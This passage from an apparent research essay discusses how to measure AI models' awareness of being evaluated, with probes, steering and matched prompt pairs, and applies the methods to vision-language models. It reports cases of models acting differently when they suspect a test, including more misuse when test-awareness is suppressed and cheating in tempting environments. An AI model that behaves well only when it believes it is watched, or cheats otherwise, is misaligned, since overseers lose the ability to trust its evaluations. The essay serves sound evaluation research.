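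Pairs of prompts with matched wording, such as those Heidari and colleagues used, address the format objection, because a difference of means can't contain much about format if both prompts in a pair share it. But matching helps only when the direction is built. Heidari and colleagues still tested the direction by comparing a benchmark with user conversations, which differ in topic, style and length, so a direction with some other meaning could separate the two by chance at one of many layers.

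The best check combines the two designs by training on matched pairs and testing on crossed formats. Nayan and colleagues did this with ten Gemma models, using contrastive pairs and Devbunova's dataset. AUROC at the best layer ranged from 0.63 to 0.75, but the average over layers was between 0.46 and 0.60. These results are some evidence of a signal beyond format, but the scores are much lower than the near-perfect ones on uncontrolled data.

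### Steering in a developer's own audit

Anthropic (2026) investigated evaluation awareness in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, and the blogger thezvi quotes the main steering result in *Claude Opus 4.6*. During automated audits of the model's behaviour, Anthropic inhibited the model's representations of being in a test. Some misaligned behaviour became modestly more common, particularly misuse and cooperation with harmful system prompts, while results on other evaluations changed little.

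This could mean that the model would assist with more misuse in real deployment than in the audits. Anthropic also offers another explanation, that suspecting a test is part of how the model recognises misuse. In that case, the model would have the same suspicion when a real user made such a request, and removing it would make the model less careful than it is in practice. To help decide between these explanations, researchers could steer the model on harmful requests from real use and check whether it normally represents those as tests too.

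The small effect is also hard to interpret. According to thezvi, the steering reduced how often the model mentioned being in a test but had less influence on unstated awareness. If much of that awareness remained, the audits may have underestimated its effect on behaviour.

Published measurements for newer models cover the frequency of evaluation awareness better than its effect on behaviour. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of audit transcripts, a judge using interpretability tools concluded that the model had treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36%. cheema objects that the card gives almost no estimate of how the model's behaviour would change without this awareness. Estimating that change requires a second run in which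 the model's awareness is different.

The simplest causal test is to change the prompt and run the model again. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a tentative experiment that put Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment that tempts models to cheat. Adding a line that described the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut the rate of cheating from 34% to 7%. The same line cut Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. The line might work as a warning as well as information, so the result doesn't identify the internal cause. But Fable 5.2's cheating rate responds strongly to what the model is told about its situation, so it is a useful measure of the effect of steering.

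### What carries over to vision-language models

A mirage experiment could record the same measurements separately for each question: the probe's score, the model's statement about whether it used the image, and whether its answers change when the image does. Even if the probe's score barely predicted whether the answers change with the image, steering might still affect whether they do, as it affected the model's talk about tests.

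If steering at one layer has no effect, that is only weak evidence that a mirage direction does not drive behaviour. The experimenter should also steer at several layers at once, using random vectors of the same total strength as a control. Strong steering is more likely to mislead in the paired-image test than in a count of remarks about tests, because a model that answers "yes" to every X-ray after strong steering will look as if it had stopped using its images.

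The readouts should also include tasks not used to find the direction. HarmBench was informative because its requests do not ask whether the model is in a test. A direction learned from chest X-rays could be tested on paired photographs that require counting or naming colours. If the direction controls image use in general, steering along it should also change how much those answers depend on the image.

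The labels used in studies of evaluation awareness do not carry over to testing whether a VLM uses its image. Researchers know whether a prompt came from a benchmark or from a user, and they can turn one into the other by changing a few words. These labels describe the prompt, but not how the model interprets it. In a VLM, researchers can label images as missing or mismatched, but they cannot tell from the input whether the model uses the correct image when given one. Instructing the model to ignore the image would create matched pairs with known labels, but the resulting direction might control only whether the model obeys that instruction.
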